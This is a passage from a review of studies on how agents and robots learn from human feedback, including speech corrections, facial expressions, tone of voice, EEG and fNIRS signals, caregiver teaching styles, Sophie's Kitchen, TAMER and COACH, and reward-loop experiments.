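Some of their feedback was contradictory or garbled. One participant said "stay away" while mistakenly steering towards the obstacle, and QuickLAP avoided the wrong update that the steering alone would have caused. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", and the language model inferred the right word because there was a cone on the road. These are single incidents, and Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well the method handles contradictions in general.

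The method is also slow for a moving car. Recording the speech took about one second, transcribing it took one to two, and each of the two queries took 0.4 to 1.5, for a total of about three to six seconds. Abi Nader and colleagues expect smaller models and on-device transcription to cut the total to less than a second.

Another weakness is that the language model supplies its own confidence value. If that value is high for a misunderstanding, the rule gives most of the weight to the wrong suggestion and little to a correct movement of the wheel. Abi Nader and colleagues assumed the values were reasonably accurate and haven't yet tested what happens when they aren't.

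## Studies that read tone of voice, faces and brain activity

Besides giving deliberate instructions such as "go left", people react to a robot without meaning to teach it. They frown, groan or smile, and their brain activity changes when they see a mistake. These reactions are called implicit feedback, and a robot that could use them would learn from people who were only watching it.

Researchers don't know in advance how much reward a frown should represent, so they estimate it from examples. They record people watching an agent whose true performance is known, either because the task has a score or because the agent is programmed to make mistakes. They then train a model to predict the score or the mistake from people's reactions. Finally, they test whether the predictions can train a learner, or at least rank good behaviour above bad. Some studies skip this last step.

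### Faces watching a taxi

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied this design to faces in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Earlier researchers had asked people to teach with their expressions, and several had counted every smile as praise. Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who didn't know they were teaching.

Cui and colleagues had 17 participants, mostly computer science students, watch a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock or 5 for hitting a parked car. To make participants care about the result, the researchers gave each one $12 in poker chips, charged them $4 to hire the taxi for each session, and added or removed chips according to its score. They told participants only that they were recording reactions for research. The taxi chose at random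 whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars, which gave participants plenty to react to.

The six researchers first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each participant next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, and guessed which type of object was worth most and which least. They scored the guesses with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random guessing. The best researcher scored 0.57, which means ordering about 78 percent of pairs correctly. The average was 0.21, or about 60 percent, and one researcher did worse than chance. The faces contained information about the rewards, but most researchers couldn't extract much of it.

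Frowns tended to follow bad events, and nods tended to follow good ones. Smiles were common but not strongly linked to either, so a program that treated every smile as praise would have received mostly noise from these people.

Cui and colleagues then trained a neural network to estimate the rewards from the video. Existing software measured facial movements and head position, and the network used a short stretch of these measurements after each event to estimate how likely each of the three rewards was. The researchers gave it no information about the game so that they could later apply it to a different task.

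A single expression is weak evidence, so the program combines the expressions from a whole episode. It starts by treating the six ways of assigning three rewards to three types of object as equally likely. If the taxi reaches an object of type A, the network might give a probability of 50 percent to a reward of 6, 30 percent to −1 and 20 percent to −5. The program then multiplies the probability of each assignment by the network's probability for the reward that assignment gives to A. The chance that A is the passenger, which is worth 6, rises from 33 to 50 percent, and a second identical reaction raises it to 66 percent.

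The rankings were significantly better than chance on episodes that Cui and colleagues had kept out of the training data. However, these episodes came from the same 17 people as the training data, so the network had been trained on other recordings of their faces.

They also ran a live test with ten new people, in which the taxi changed its behaviour in response to their reactions. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, they tested unpaid friends at home. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than a random policy would, and in seven the program's final best guess was a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. Its confidence was high at the end of only three. The taxi's problem was easier than the table-wiping robot's, because the taxi could already plan a good route for any set of rewards and only had to find out which of six possible rankings was right.

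To see whether the network worked on another task, Cui and colleagues had 14 of the participants watch a real robot arm sort rubbish. The participants earned $2 when the arm put a can in the recycling bin and lost $1 when it put in anything else. The network, trained only on the taxi recordings, rated how positive each person's face looked during eight fixed sequences of movements. Averaged over all participants, the ratings ranked the sequences with a tau of 0.70. This is good evidence that a model of these people's faces can carry over to a second task, though it is weak evidence of how the model would do with strangers. The arm didn't learn from the ratings.

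MacGlashan and colleagues had argued that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than the learner's usual behaviour, a quantity called the advantage. Cui and colleagues trained networks to predict the advantage from faces, along with several other measures. The networks memorised their training data and, on new recordings, did no better than a program that always predicts the average. Cui and colleagues suspect this happened because successive moments of video look almost the same but can have quite different advantages. Their recordings therefore don't show whether a frown means "that was bad" or "that was worse than I expected".

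### What tone adds to a word

A speech recogniser returns the same word whether a teacher says "no" calmly or in alarm. The two differ in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024) studied what prosody adds by allowing teachers to say only "yes" and "no".

In early trials by Knierim and colleagues with a robot that followed a fixed route, teachers seemed to stop varying their tone, presumably because it had no effect. But nobody could build a program that responded to tone without first knowing how teachers use it. The researchers therefore had a person secretly control the robot, a method known as Wizard of Oz. In each of 14 pairs of people, one person taught while the other heard the teacher's voice and steered the robot from another computer. The robot had to carry a nut to a squirrel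 and avoid three bombs, but the person steering saw only an empty grid. The teachers believed that a program was analyzing how they spoke, and the researchers asked them to speak as they would to a two-year-old.

Thirteen of the 14 teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes", and seven used a different pitch. This doesn't help a program that recognises the words, because they already separate praise from criticism. Tone would be more useful if it showed how good or bad an action was, so Knierim and colleagues compared loudness with the advantage of the action. They found a significant correlation for only three teachers, and for one of them it was in the opposite direction. There was no significant correlation for the group as a whole.

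Even the positive correlations may partly reflect the teachers' choice of words. Knierim and colleagues multiplied loudness by 1 for "yes" and by −1 for "no" before comparing it with the advantage, so a teacher who chose the right words in a completely flat voice would also have produced a positive correlation.

They then tested whether tone could improve learning with TAMER, the method that predicts a trainer's judgement of each action. In the ordinary version, every "yes" counts as 1 and every "no" as −1. In the new version, the size of the number depended on loudness, energy and pitch, compared with the teacher's voice when reading a paragraph aloud. They used the four sessions with complete records. For three of the four teachers, TAMER learned the best action in significantly more situations with tone than without it, but the average difference across all four wasn't significant. TAMER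 learned from recordings after the sessions, so the teachers never responded to what it had learned.

In a second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". In Seaquest and Space Invaders, a higher-pitched "yes" tended to accompany more points, and a higher-pitched "no" fewer points. In Ms. Pac-Man, the pattern was too weak to be significant.

Knierim and colleagues used this speech to help a program infer the games' rewards from the person's play. The program's average score rose by 60 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, 44 percent in Space Invaders and 4 percent in Seaquest. These figures come from the best of three training runs for each game. The comparison program received no speech, so the gain could come from the words, the pitch or both.

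### Brain responses to mistakes

When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response called an error-related potential, which electroencephalography (EEG) can detect through electrodes on the scalp. The response is involuntary, so a person could in principle evaluate a robot without speaking, moving or pressing anything.

Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, turned this response into a reward for a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a marked place without hitting four other objects. Kim and colleagues trained a small neural network, the decoder, on two-second pieces of EEG from people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each of the 12 people, they trained it on recordings from the other 11. The decoder estimates the probability p that the person has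 just seen an error, and the program uses this as a reward:

reward from EEG = 1 − p

If the decoder is 80 percent sure of an error, the reward is 0.2, and if it is 80 percent sure there was none, the reward is 0.8. The program adds a weighted share of this to the ordinary reward. For most people the decoder was right 70 to 90 percent of the time, though for a few it was barely better than chance.

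Kim and colleagues compared three kinds of reward. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions. The dense reward also included a hand-designed score for staying close to an ideal path. The third combined the sparse reward with the EEG signal. Training with each reward lasted 150,000 steps, and the table gives the success rate in each third of training.

| Reward | First third | Second third | Last third |
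|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Sparse plus EEG | 2% | 17% | 39% |
| Dense | 6% | 25% | 54% |

The EEG signal therefore appears to have provided much of the benefit of a carefully designed reward. But the 12 people who produced it never saw this arm. Kim and colleagues took the EEG from a public dataset, recorded while people watched a different robot, and replayed it to the decoder during training as if it were live.

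This makes the result hard to interpret. The arm could learn from the reward only if the program replayed error recordings when the arm moved badly and the other recordings when it moved well. Kim and colleagues describe feeding the decoder a time-aligned stream of recordings, but no rule for matching the recordings to good and bad movements. If there was such a rule, it evaluated the arm's movements, and the EEG only added realistic noise to those evaluations. If there wasn't, the improvement needs another explanation.

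The same point applies to the arm's route. The arm took less direct paths with the EEG reward than with the dense reward. Kim and colleagues attribute this to people's preference for keeping well clear of obstacles, but the recordings can't reflect a preference about these obstacles because the people never saw them.

In a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) replayed the same dataset for a similar task with 250,000 steps of training. They changed the reward to 0.5 − p, so that an uncertain decoder adds almost nothing and a probable error brings a penalty. The results depended heavily on the weight given to the EEG signal. The arm succeeded in 22 percent of attempts without EEG, 37 percent with a weight of 0.3, and only 14 percent with a weight of 0.5, whereas the heaviest weight, 0.7, worked best in the earlier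 experiment. Kim, Shin and Jang suggest that a heavy weight amplifies the decoder's mistakes and makes the arm too cautious, which fits with the arm having the fewest collisions at 0.5. However, success rates varied so much between runs that the best weight is uncertain even for this task.

Other researchers are still working on the decoder. For *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded blood flow at the front of the brain with a headband that shines infrared light through the skull. This method tolerates movement better than EEG, but the signal takes five to seven seconds to develop. Their 25 participants watched or steered agents in three tasks: landing a spacecraft, flying a bird between pipes, and moving a block with a robot arm. When participants only watched, the agent started well and switched to poor behaviour at a random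 point, so the researchers knew when it began to fail.

Santaniello and colleagues scored their models with F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 100 percent. The models reached 67 percent when separating good from poor behaviour, and 46 percent when also separating poor behaviour from the worst. Models trained on other people did worse on a new person, but adding a small sample of that person's data raised their scores by 17 percent on the two-way task and 41 percent on the three-way task. They haven't yet used the predictions to train an agent.

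### Feedback from someone who is busy

In most of these studies, people only had to watch. In a kitchen or a workshop, people usually have their own work to do, so they may frown at something other than the robot.

In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction at Yale University, describes an online experiment in which people played a version of Space Invaders with an artificial partner. The researchers could use people's faces, gaze and head movements to predict fairly well which kind of partner each person preferred. But some of the strongest reactions were to events in the player's own game. One woman looked confused and upset just after losing her first life, and a program could easily have taken her expression as criticism of her partner.

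Candon also points out that expressions differ between people and between cultures, and that a sarcastic "good job" doesn't mean the robot did well. She started her doctorate hoping to use implicit feedback alone, but found it too hard and began to combine it with deliberate feedback. Deliberate feedback is easier to interpret but can be scarce. When her group let players rate a robot partner during a game, the players gave few ratings because they were busy playing.

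*Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined explicit and implicit feedback in a pizza-making task. A robot arm passes ingredients to a person, who assembles the pizza and can press a button to mark the robot's behaviour as good or bad. The implicit feedback comes from what the person does with the ingredients rather than from their face. For example, someone who always adds cheese before sauce probably wants the robot to pass the cheese first. Such actions are easier to interpret than facial expressions because they are part of the shared task.

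The program treats each action as a choice between the actions available at that moment. It assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what they prefer:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The reward includes how well the action fits the person's preferences, and β measures how consistently the person follows them. Suppose the cheese and the sauce are both within reach, and the preferred one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. With β at 1, the person takes the preferred one 73 percent of the time. If they take the cheese, the odds that they prefer cheese first become 2.7 to 1. With β at 10, the same choice would make the odds about 22,000 to 1, so a program that overestimates β draws firm conclusions from an accidental choice. Button presses enter the calculation in a similar way, with "good" meaning that the robot's action was better than its alternatives and "bad" meaning that something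 else would have been better.

In simulations, the combined method's estimates of the preferences had an error of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. The simulated person rated every step and never made a mistake. The error grew when the program assumed a wrong value for β.

Candon and colleagues then had 21 people each make three pizzas with a real robot. The participants had chosen their preferences from a list, so the researchers knew the correct answer. The final column shows how often a simulated robot would act against those preferences if it used the estimates.

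| Feedback used | Error in estimated preferences | Conflicting robot actions |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| Person's own actions | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The combination had the lowest error, but the overall difference between the methods wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues urge caution. Actions alone also produced slightly fewer conflicts than the combination. These results seem to support using a person's own actions more strongly than they support combining them with buttons. The program learned from the records afterwards, so the robot didn't adapt to anyone while they worked together.

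Candon's result partly supports the idea that people can give feedback with no extra effort, since they had to handle the ingredients anyway. Giving feedback through faces and brain signals takes more effort than it seems to. People have to face a camera or wear electrodes or a headband, and in the taxi experiment they had to give the agent their full attention. Models also tend to need recordings from each new user, so people may have to sit through a calibration session first.

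### From recordings to live teaching

A model that interprets recorded reactions well may still teach an agent poorly, because the agent in a recording behaves the same way whatever the model predicts. In live teaching, each prediction changes the agent, which then provokes new reactions. For example, a person may stop frowning at a mistake they have seen 20 times, or start frowning at one they used to forgive. Candon's *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users* presents REACT, a database of people's reactions and deliberate ratings recorded over the course of two kinds of interaction. Such data can show how reactions develop, but not how they would change if the robot were learning from them.

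At the same decoder accuracy, error reports become less reliable as the agent improves. Suppose a decoder is right 80 percent of the time, for mistakes and correct actions alike. If the robot makes a mistake in half of its actions, the decoder reports 40 real errors and 10 false ones per 100 actions, so a fifth of its reports are wrong. If the robot makes a mistake in only a tenth of its actions, the decoder reports 8 real errors and 18 false ones, so more than two thirds are wrong. A learner that averages many reports for each action can cope with this, but a robot that stops whenever the decoder reports an error would usually stop after a correct action.

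People may also behave differently once they know the robot is reading them. Teachers in Knierim's early trials seemed to flatten their tone for a robot that didn't respond, and a responsive robot could prompt them to exaggerate it. Cui and colleagues warn that people could fake reactions to steer a robot for their own purposes, which could endanger others in a busy hospital corridor. Participants in their main experiment had no reason to try this, because they didn't know anyone would use their faces to teach a machine.

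## Observation of caregivers and untrained teachers

Researchers have watched people teach, without telling them how to teach, to find out what they mean by "good" and "bad". Some recorded parents teaching children too young to follow an explanation, and others had untrained adults train a machine.

### How adults speak to infants

Adults usually speak to infants in a higher and more varied pitch than they use with each other, with longer vowels, shorter utterances and simpler words, according to *Pitch characteristics of real-world infant-directed speech vary with pragmatic context*. *Vocal communication across cultures* describes early work by Ferguson, who found many common features in the baby talk of six languages, including Arabic, Comanche and Spanish, and some features specific to one language.

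*Investigation of Pitch and Tone Preference of Preschool Children in Mandarin* presents two main explanations of what child-directed speech does for the child. One is that it makes the sounds of the language easier to tell apart. The other is that it holds the child's attention and conveys emotion.

In *Ab initio word recognition in infant- and adult-directed continuous speech*, adults who were complete beginners in a language recognised words better after hearing them in infant-directed sentences than in adult-directed ones, so the benefit isn't limited to babies. But infants seem to like infant-directed speech mainly for its warmth. The review *Motherese in Interaction* reports that six-month-olds showed no preference for it when both kinds of speech conveyed the same emotion, and preferred adult-directed speech when it was more positive.

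Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, used the emotional side of this speech to communicate with a robot. They started from the psychologist Anne Fernald's finding that mothers speaking different languages use similar pitch patterns for similar purposes:

- praise ("Good girl!") rises and then falls steeply
- prohibition ("Don't do that!") is low and loud, in short bursts
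- a call for attention rises
- comfort falls smoothly

### A robot that responded to tone

Kismet was a robot head with large eyes and movable ears, eyebrows and lips. Breazeal and Aryananda wrote a program that sorted speech into Fernald's four types, plus neutral speech, using only pitch and loudness. They trained it on 726 recordings of two women who often worked with the robot.

The program sorted each utterance in stages, first using loudness to separate comfort and quiet neutral speech from everything else. Among the louder utterances, a low average pitch with strongly varying loudness indicated prohibition, while praise and calls for attention both had a high pitch. The program told those two apart by checking for the steep rise and fall typical of praise. It correctly classified 82 percent of 371 new utterances by the same two women.

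Breazeal and Aryananda then asked five other women, aged 23 to 54, to praise, scold, comfort and call the robot. The women spoke English, Russian, French, German and Indonesian. An observer rated how strongly each utterance conveyed its message, and the table shows the share of utterances that the program recognised.

| Message | Strong | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 72% | 40% | 7% |
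| Prohibition | 87% | 33% | 30% |
| Attention | 40% | 58% | 44% |
| Comfort | 62% | 50% | 0% |

The program never confused praise with prohibition, even when the message was weak, but it classified most weak praise as neutral. Such errors don't reverse the meaning of feedback, so they lower the probability that a learner receives feedback more than they lower the feedback's consistency.

Calls for attention were a more serious problem, because the program classified 27 of the 60 as praise. One reason was that the women often said the robot's name, Kismet, with the rising and falling pitch of praise. If Kismet had been learning from praise, calling its name would often have rewarded whatever it was doing.

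The program's output changed Kismet's face and posture, so that the robot smiled after praise and lowered its head and frowned after a scolding. Kismet wasn't learning a task, and Breazeal and Aryananda left the use of the voice as a training signal for later work.

The robot's expressions still affected how the women spoke. They repeated a message, often with more exaggeration, until the robot's face showed the reaction they wanted. Several felt "terrible" or guilty after a successful scolding, and one of the two regular speakers kept apologising to the robot. The women had scolded it because the researchers asked them to. A teacher free to choose might well criticise such a robot less than its behaviour warrants.

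### How parents demonstrate a task

Parents also exaggerate their movements with infants, a style researchers call motionese. They use wider gestures than they do with adults, repeat them more and pause for longer. Deaf mothers similarly use slower, larger and more repetitive signs with their infants.

Nagai and Rohlfing (2009), in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*, examined what the way parents demonstrate actions to infants would highlight for a robot that knew nothing about the task. They filmed 15 parents showing how to stack four coloured cups, first to their infant, aged 8 to 11 months, and then to their spouse. A program with no model of a cup or a person searched the videos for the places that stood out most in colour, brightness, edges, flicker or movement.

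While parents stacked the cups, their faces stood out significantly more in demonstrations for infants than in those for their spouses. With infants, parents tended to stop their hands just before or after one cup disappeared into another, and to speak or smile at the child. They also talked to their spouses, but kept their hands moving. The cups tended to stand out more in the demonstrations for infants just before the task began and just after it ended, though this difference was not statistically significant. Some parents held still at these moments, so the bright cups were the most noticeable thing in view, while others tapped the first cup on the tray.

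Nagai and Rohlfing conclude that parents mark the start, end and important steps of an action, which could help a robot work out the goal. Unlike a reward or a command, this shows the learner where to look. However, every parent taught the infant before the adult, so practice may partly explain why the demonstrations to adults were smoother. The videos also weren't used to teach a robot, which would have had to recognize that the mother's smile was a comment on the action, not part of what it should copy.

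### Is the parent-like trainer a finding or an analogy?

Research has found that parents teach in this way, but it is less certain that people teach robots as they teach infants. Whether they do seems to depend on the robot.

Nagai and Rohlfing cite experiments by Levin and colleagues in which people adapted their teaching to a picture of a computer learner much as they did to a picture of an infant. In Nagai and Rohlfing's own work, people also exaggerated their demonstrations for a simulated robot whose gaze followed whatever stood out most. Baraka and colleagues report that people tend to teach robots as they would teach children, for example by adjusting their help to what the learner seems to understand.

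A robot's appearance also affects how people talk to it. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) describes earlier studies in which people used baby talk with a robot if they found it cute, and in which people said "thank you" to a human-shaped robot but "good", as if to a pet, to a four-legged one. Kismet's designers gave it infant-like features to encourage baby talk. All five women exaggerated their speech, but the experiment had no adult-looking robot for comparison, so it is unclear how much of this was due to the design.

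In the table-wiping experiments, "parent-like" is mostly an analogy. The artificial trainers don't watch where the learner is looking, pause at an important moment or offer comfort. Kismet's program recognised four messages, but it isn't obvious how a learning rule that accepts only rewards and actions could use two of them, attention and comfort. Robot designers can reasonably draw ideas from the analogy, but an experiment with such a trainer isn't evidence about parents.

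### Sophie's Kitchen

For their 2006 study, Thomaz and colleagues built a computer game in which players taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, mix them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1.

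Sophie used Q-learning. Players could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse up or down. They could also click on an object first to link the message to it. The learning program treated every message as an ordinary reward, but the researchers recorded the clicks to find out what players were trying to communicate.

The 18 participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, with wide variation. Thomaz and colleagues told them they could only give feedback and could not tell Sophie what to do. Participants earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone at the end. All but one taught Sophie the task.

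### Rewards for actions that had not happened yet

Many players tried to tell Sophie what to do anyway. Object rewards meant as feedback should have concerned the object Sophie had just used, but for eight players, fewer than half did. The clearest sign of this was a reward for the empty bowl or tray while it was on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions leads to that situation, so the praise could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards, and many said in interviews they had used object rewards to point to the next object.

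The learning program could not interpret a reward as a suggestion for the next action. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, and a player sends a reward of 1 on the bowl to suggest picking it up. The program credits the reward to putting down the spoon. With Sophie's learning rate of 0.3, the value of that action ends up 0.3 higher than it would have been without the reward, while the value of picking up the bowl stays the same.

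This evidence comes from a feature that invited players to point at objects by clicking on them. When players sent a reward without clicking on an object, it's unclear from the record whether they meant it for the last action or the next one. The study shows that most players tried to guide Sophie, but not what share of their rewards was guidance.

### More praise than criticism

On average, 70 percent of a player's rewards were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most players already gave more praise than criticism in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still performing badly.

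Thomaz and colleagues suggest two explanations. Players may have wanted to motivate Sophie, as they would a person, and several said they believed praise would work better. Or they may have given up on criticism because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it. The guidance may also have contributed, because a player who wants Sophie to pick up the bowl will mark the bowl as good.

Eggers and colleagues saw the same bias in a setting where the robot couldn't improve. Their 14 participants watched recordings of a real robot arm moving a soft toy, and pressed one key for praise and another for criticism. The robot had a tablet for a face, with either large eyes in the middle or small eyes near the top. Each participant saw two successes and two clear failures of each version. Participants rated the large-eyed face significantly cuter, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 2.8.

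The average ratio of praise to criticism was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the other. The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.061 in a one-sided test for an increase), and the ratios varied widely between people. The extra praise wasn't necessarily mistaken either, because participants could comment throughout each recording and a failed attempt may contain some good movements. In a stronger example, which Eggers and colleagues take from Knox and Stone, 17 percent of trainers in a Tetris experiment kept praising an agent that played terribly.

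Eggers and colleagues also tried a modified version of TAMER that checks a trainer's praise against the task's own reward. If the trainer often praises bad actions, it randomly turns some of the praise into criticism. In a small grid game, it scored higher than ordinary TAMER when there was too much praise. But it needs a reward function, which TAMER was designed to do without.

### Teachers who change as they learn about the learner

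Thomaz and colleagues found that feedback became more frequent over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected players to lose interest and give less. Players averaged 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were sending about one per action or more. If several rewards arrived during one action, the program used only the latest, so the others had no effect.

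The players explained that they had gradually realised their feedback was working. Sophie seemed to improve in jumps, because the effects of learning became visible only when a new attempt began. Once players understood this, they put more effort into teaching. They also worked out that object rewards had no special effect, and many stopped using them.

This pattern is the opposite of the fading advice that Cruz and colleagues used to imitate a tiring trainer. It also suits Q-learning agents badly, because they benefit most from early rewards. It doesn't obviously fit the idea that praise fades as a learner masters a task either, although we can't tell from the reward counts whether players became stricter about what they praised.

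### Giving each message its own channel

Thomaz and colleagues redesigned the game around these findings. Players still sent rewards with the left mouse button, but could now right-click an object to guide Sophie towards it. If a player did this before Sophie's next action, the program tried to choose an action involving that object. This is a loose form of action advice because it specifies the object but not the action.

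In a second user study, Sophie's learning improved significantly on several measures. The redesign had given players a proper way to express guidance, which may have made their rewards more accurate, and had also given the program extra information about which action to take. Either change alone could have improved learning.

*Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* gives more direct evidence that people had been mixing encouragement with evaluation. Players who had a separate button for encouragement were less inclined to use the evaluation channel for it. Their evaluations came closer to what the learning program assumed, and performance improved.

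*Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* applied the same principle to TAMER. The agent shows what it is about to do, and the trainer has two extra buttons to approve or disapprove of the intended action. The agent can then connect feedback about a future action with the right action.

Other changes were meant to make Sophie easier to understand. When several actions seemed equally good, Sophie looked back and forth between objects, which showed players where to help. After criticism, Sophie reversed the last action if possible, for example by putting down something it had just picked up. Criticism therefore had an immediate effect, unlike in the first version.

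### What teachers expect from a learner

Sophie's players eventually formed a fairly accurate picture of how the program learned. Forming one is harder when a robot's behaviour is misleading. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026) argue in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* that people expect a learner to change during the lesson, as a child would, but that many robots change only afterwards or not at all.

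Dallas and colleagues use a scale to describe how closely teaching and learning are coupled. At the lowest level, nothing the teacher does affects what the robot knows. At the next level, the robot updates once, after the whole session, and at the level above that, it updates after each attempt or part of a task. At the highest level, it updates at every step. They applied the scale to 20 papers and compared when each robot actually learned with what its behaviour conveyed to the teacher.

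The mismatch was largest at the bottom of the scale. In some studies, robots with scripted movements and a responsive gaze appeared to be learning when they weren't. Teachers changed their timing and exaggerated their demonstrations for these robots, but this couldn't improve them. Dallas and colleagues call this an illusion of learning. They also describe an illusion of influence, where teachers can decide when and how to correct a robot but the corrections have no lasting effect. Offering more ways to teach, such as touch and speech together, didn't make up for this lack of effect.

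These results suggest that a robot can prompt exaggerated, parent-like teaching just by looking attentive. Conversely, a robot that learns at every step may seem to ignore its teacher until the change is big enough to notice, a problem Sophie's players had at first.

The review is preliminary. Dallas and colleagues chose the papers from the reference list of a single publication, and they inferred what teachers perceived from how each robot displayed its learning. The tasks and robots also differed between papers, so coupling may not have caused the differences in teaching.

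### Why feedback is inconsistent

The observations point to several reasons why the same action may receive different feedback, and each distorts learning in its own way:

- Guidance sent as praise rewards the wrong action, usually the one just before the action that the teacher wants.
- Encouragement adds praise for effort or for nothing in particular, so praise becomes weaker evidence that an action was right.
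- Shifting standards make earlier feedback out of date, even if it was correct when the teacher gave it.
- Fatigue may make feedback rarer or less careful, and a learner can't tell a tired teacher's silence from a satisfied one's.
- Mistaken ideas about the learner lead people to send messages that the program can't interpret, or to stop sending ones that it needs.

None of these produces the independent random errors that policy shaping assumes. Encouragement is the simplest example. Suppose a teacher comments on equal numbers of right and wrong actions, praising 95 percent of the right ones and, out of kindness, 40 percent of the wrong ones. Praise then multiplies the odds that an action is right by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, while criticism divides them by 0.60 / 0.05, or 12. The teacher's overall consistency is 77.5 percent, so a program with a single value of C would use a factor of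 3.4 for both, giving praise too much weight and criticism too little.

Sophie's players clearly used rewards as guidance and misunderstood the object rewards, and the separate button shows that they had been mixing encouragement in with evaluation. The evidence for fatigue is much weaker. Baraka and colleagues list teachers who are tired or frustrated, change over time, or contradict each other among the problems that current algorithms neglect, but they are setting out a research agenda and don't measure how common these problems are. Sophie's players could stop whenever they liked, so the game was a poor test of fatigue.

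The main studies observed 18 people playing a computer game, 14 watching recordings and seven women talking to a robot head. They didn't vary the possible causes of inconsistent feedback one at a time, and a single "good" can have more than one cause. The cause matters because different causes call for conflicting remedies. If a teacher praises too much out of kindness, the program should give praise less weight, but if the teacher is praising to encourage the next action, the program should keep the full weight and apply it to that action.

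## Controlled experiments with live trainers

To separate the causes of inconsistent feedback, researchers have compared groups of people who taught under different conditions. The largest of these experiments used cartoon dogs and children on a screen, while those with real robots had 1 to 33 trainers.

### The same step after good and bad performances

In 2017, MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people's judgement of an action depends on how well the learner has done before. They recruited an unstated number of people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible while avoiding green ones. After every step, participants used a slider to choose a response, ranging from an electric shock or a scolding, through doing nothing, to praise and treats. The researchers scored the responses from −50 to 50.

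The dog made three trips, all programmed in advance. The first two trips differed between the three groups of participants, who knew from the start whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. On the third trip, the dog avoided the green squares but took a detour in all three groups.

| Dog's first two trips | Mean feedback for the first step of the third trip | Median |
|---|---|---|
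| Straight through the green squares ("bad") | 9.8 | 24 |
| The same detour ("alright") | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| The best route ("good") | −10.8 | −18 |

Trainers praised a step when it was an improvement and criticized the same step when it wasn't. The mean was 28 points higher after the bad trips than after the detours, a large effect of about 1.2 standard deviations. The other two groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

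This result counts against TAMER and policy shaping, which both assume that an action deserves the same judgement whatever the learner usually does. It fits COACH better, but not exactly. If feedback equalled the advantage, the dog that repeated its usual detour would have received a neutral response, and the dog that had got worse would have received the most criticism. Instead, people criticised the dog that repeated its detour at least as much as the one that had got worse. They may have been comparing it with the goal as well as with its own past. They may also have lost patience, because this dog had already taken the same detour twice and its behaviour was programmed, so it couldn't respond to feedback.

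MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train a real robot, a wheeled TurtleBot with a camera. The robot chose among five movements about 30 times a second, and the trainer used a game controller to give feedback of 1, 4 or −1. It learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes.

Three of the behaviours were simple, such as following the ball. The other two required the trainer to build on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer used a method that animal trainers call luring. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and gave a reward of 4 when it arrived. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

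With TAMER, the robot learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the other two, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. This comparison is weak evidence about which algorithm would suit ordinary users, because the only trainer was a co-author, who deliberately used strategies that COACH was designed to support, such as reducing praise as the robot improved.

### Praise as a message

A parent who gives a toddler a sweet for using the toilet may be offering an incentive to do it again or telling the child that it was the right thing to do. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments designed to distinguish these two intentions. The experiments used reward loops, which are cycles of actions that a learner can repeat to keep collecting reward. A teacher who offers incentives must avoid creating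 these loops, but a teacher who only marks steps as right or wrong can ignore them.

The task was to teach a dog to reach a house by following a path around a garden, on a grid of nine squares. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 single steps, each by a different dog, on a scale from −1 (a shock) to 1 (treats). The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step circuit that led up the path, through the garden and back to the start. On average, a dog would have earned 1.20 for each circuit.

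In case participants thought punishments counted for more than rewards, Ho and colleagues also asked them what a dog would prefer. Of the 39, 35 believed a dog would accept being scolded twice to be praised four times. When the researchers took such answers into account, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that would reward a dog for never reaching the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier account of the same experiment, reported that only one person's feedback had the pattern that suits a reward-maximising learner.

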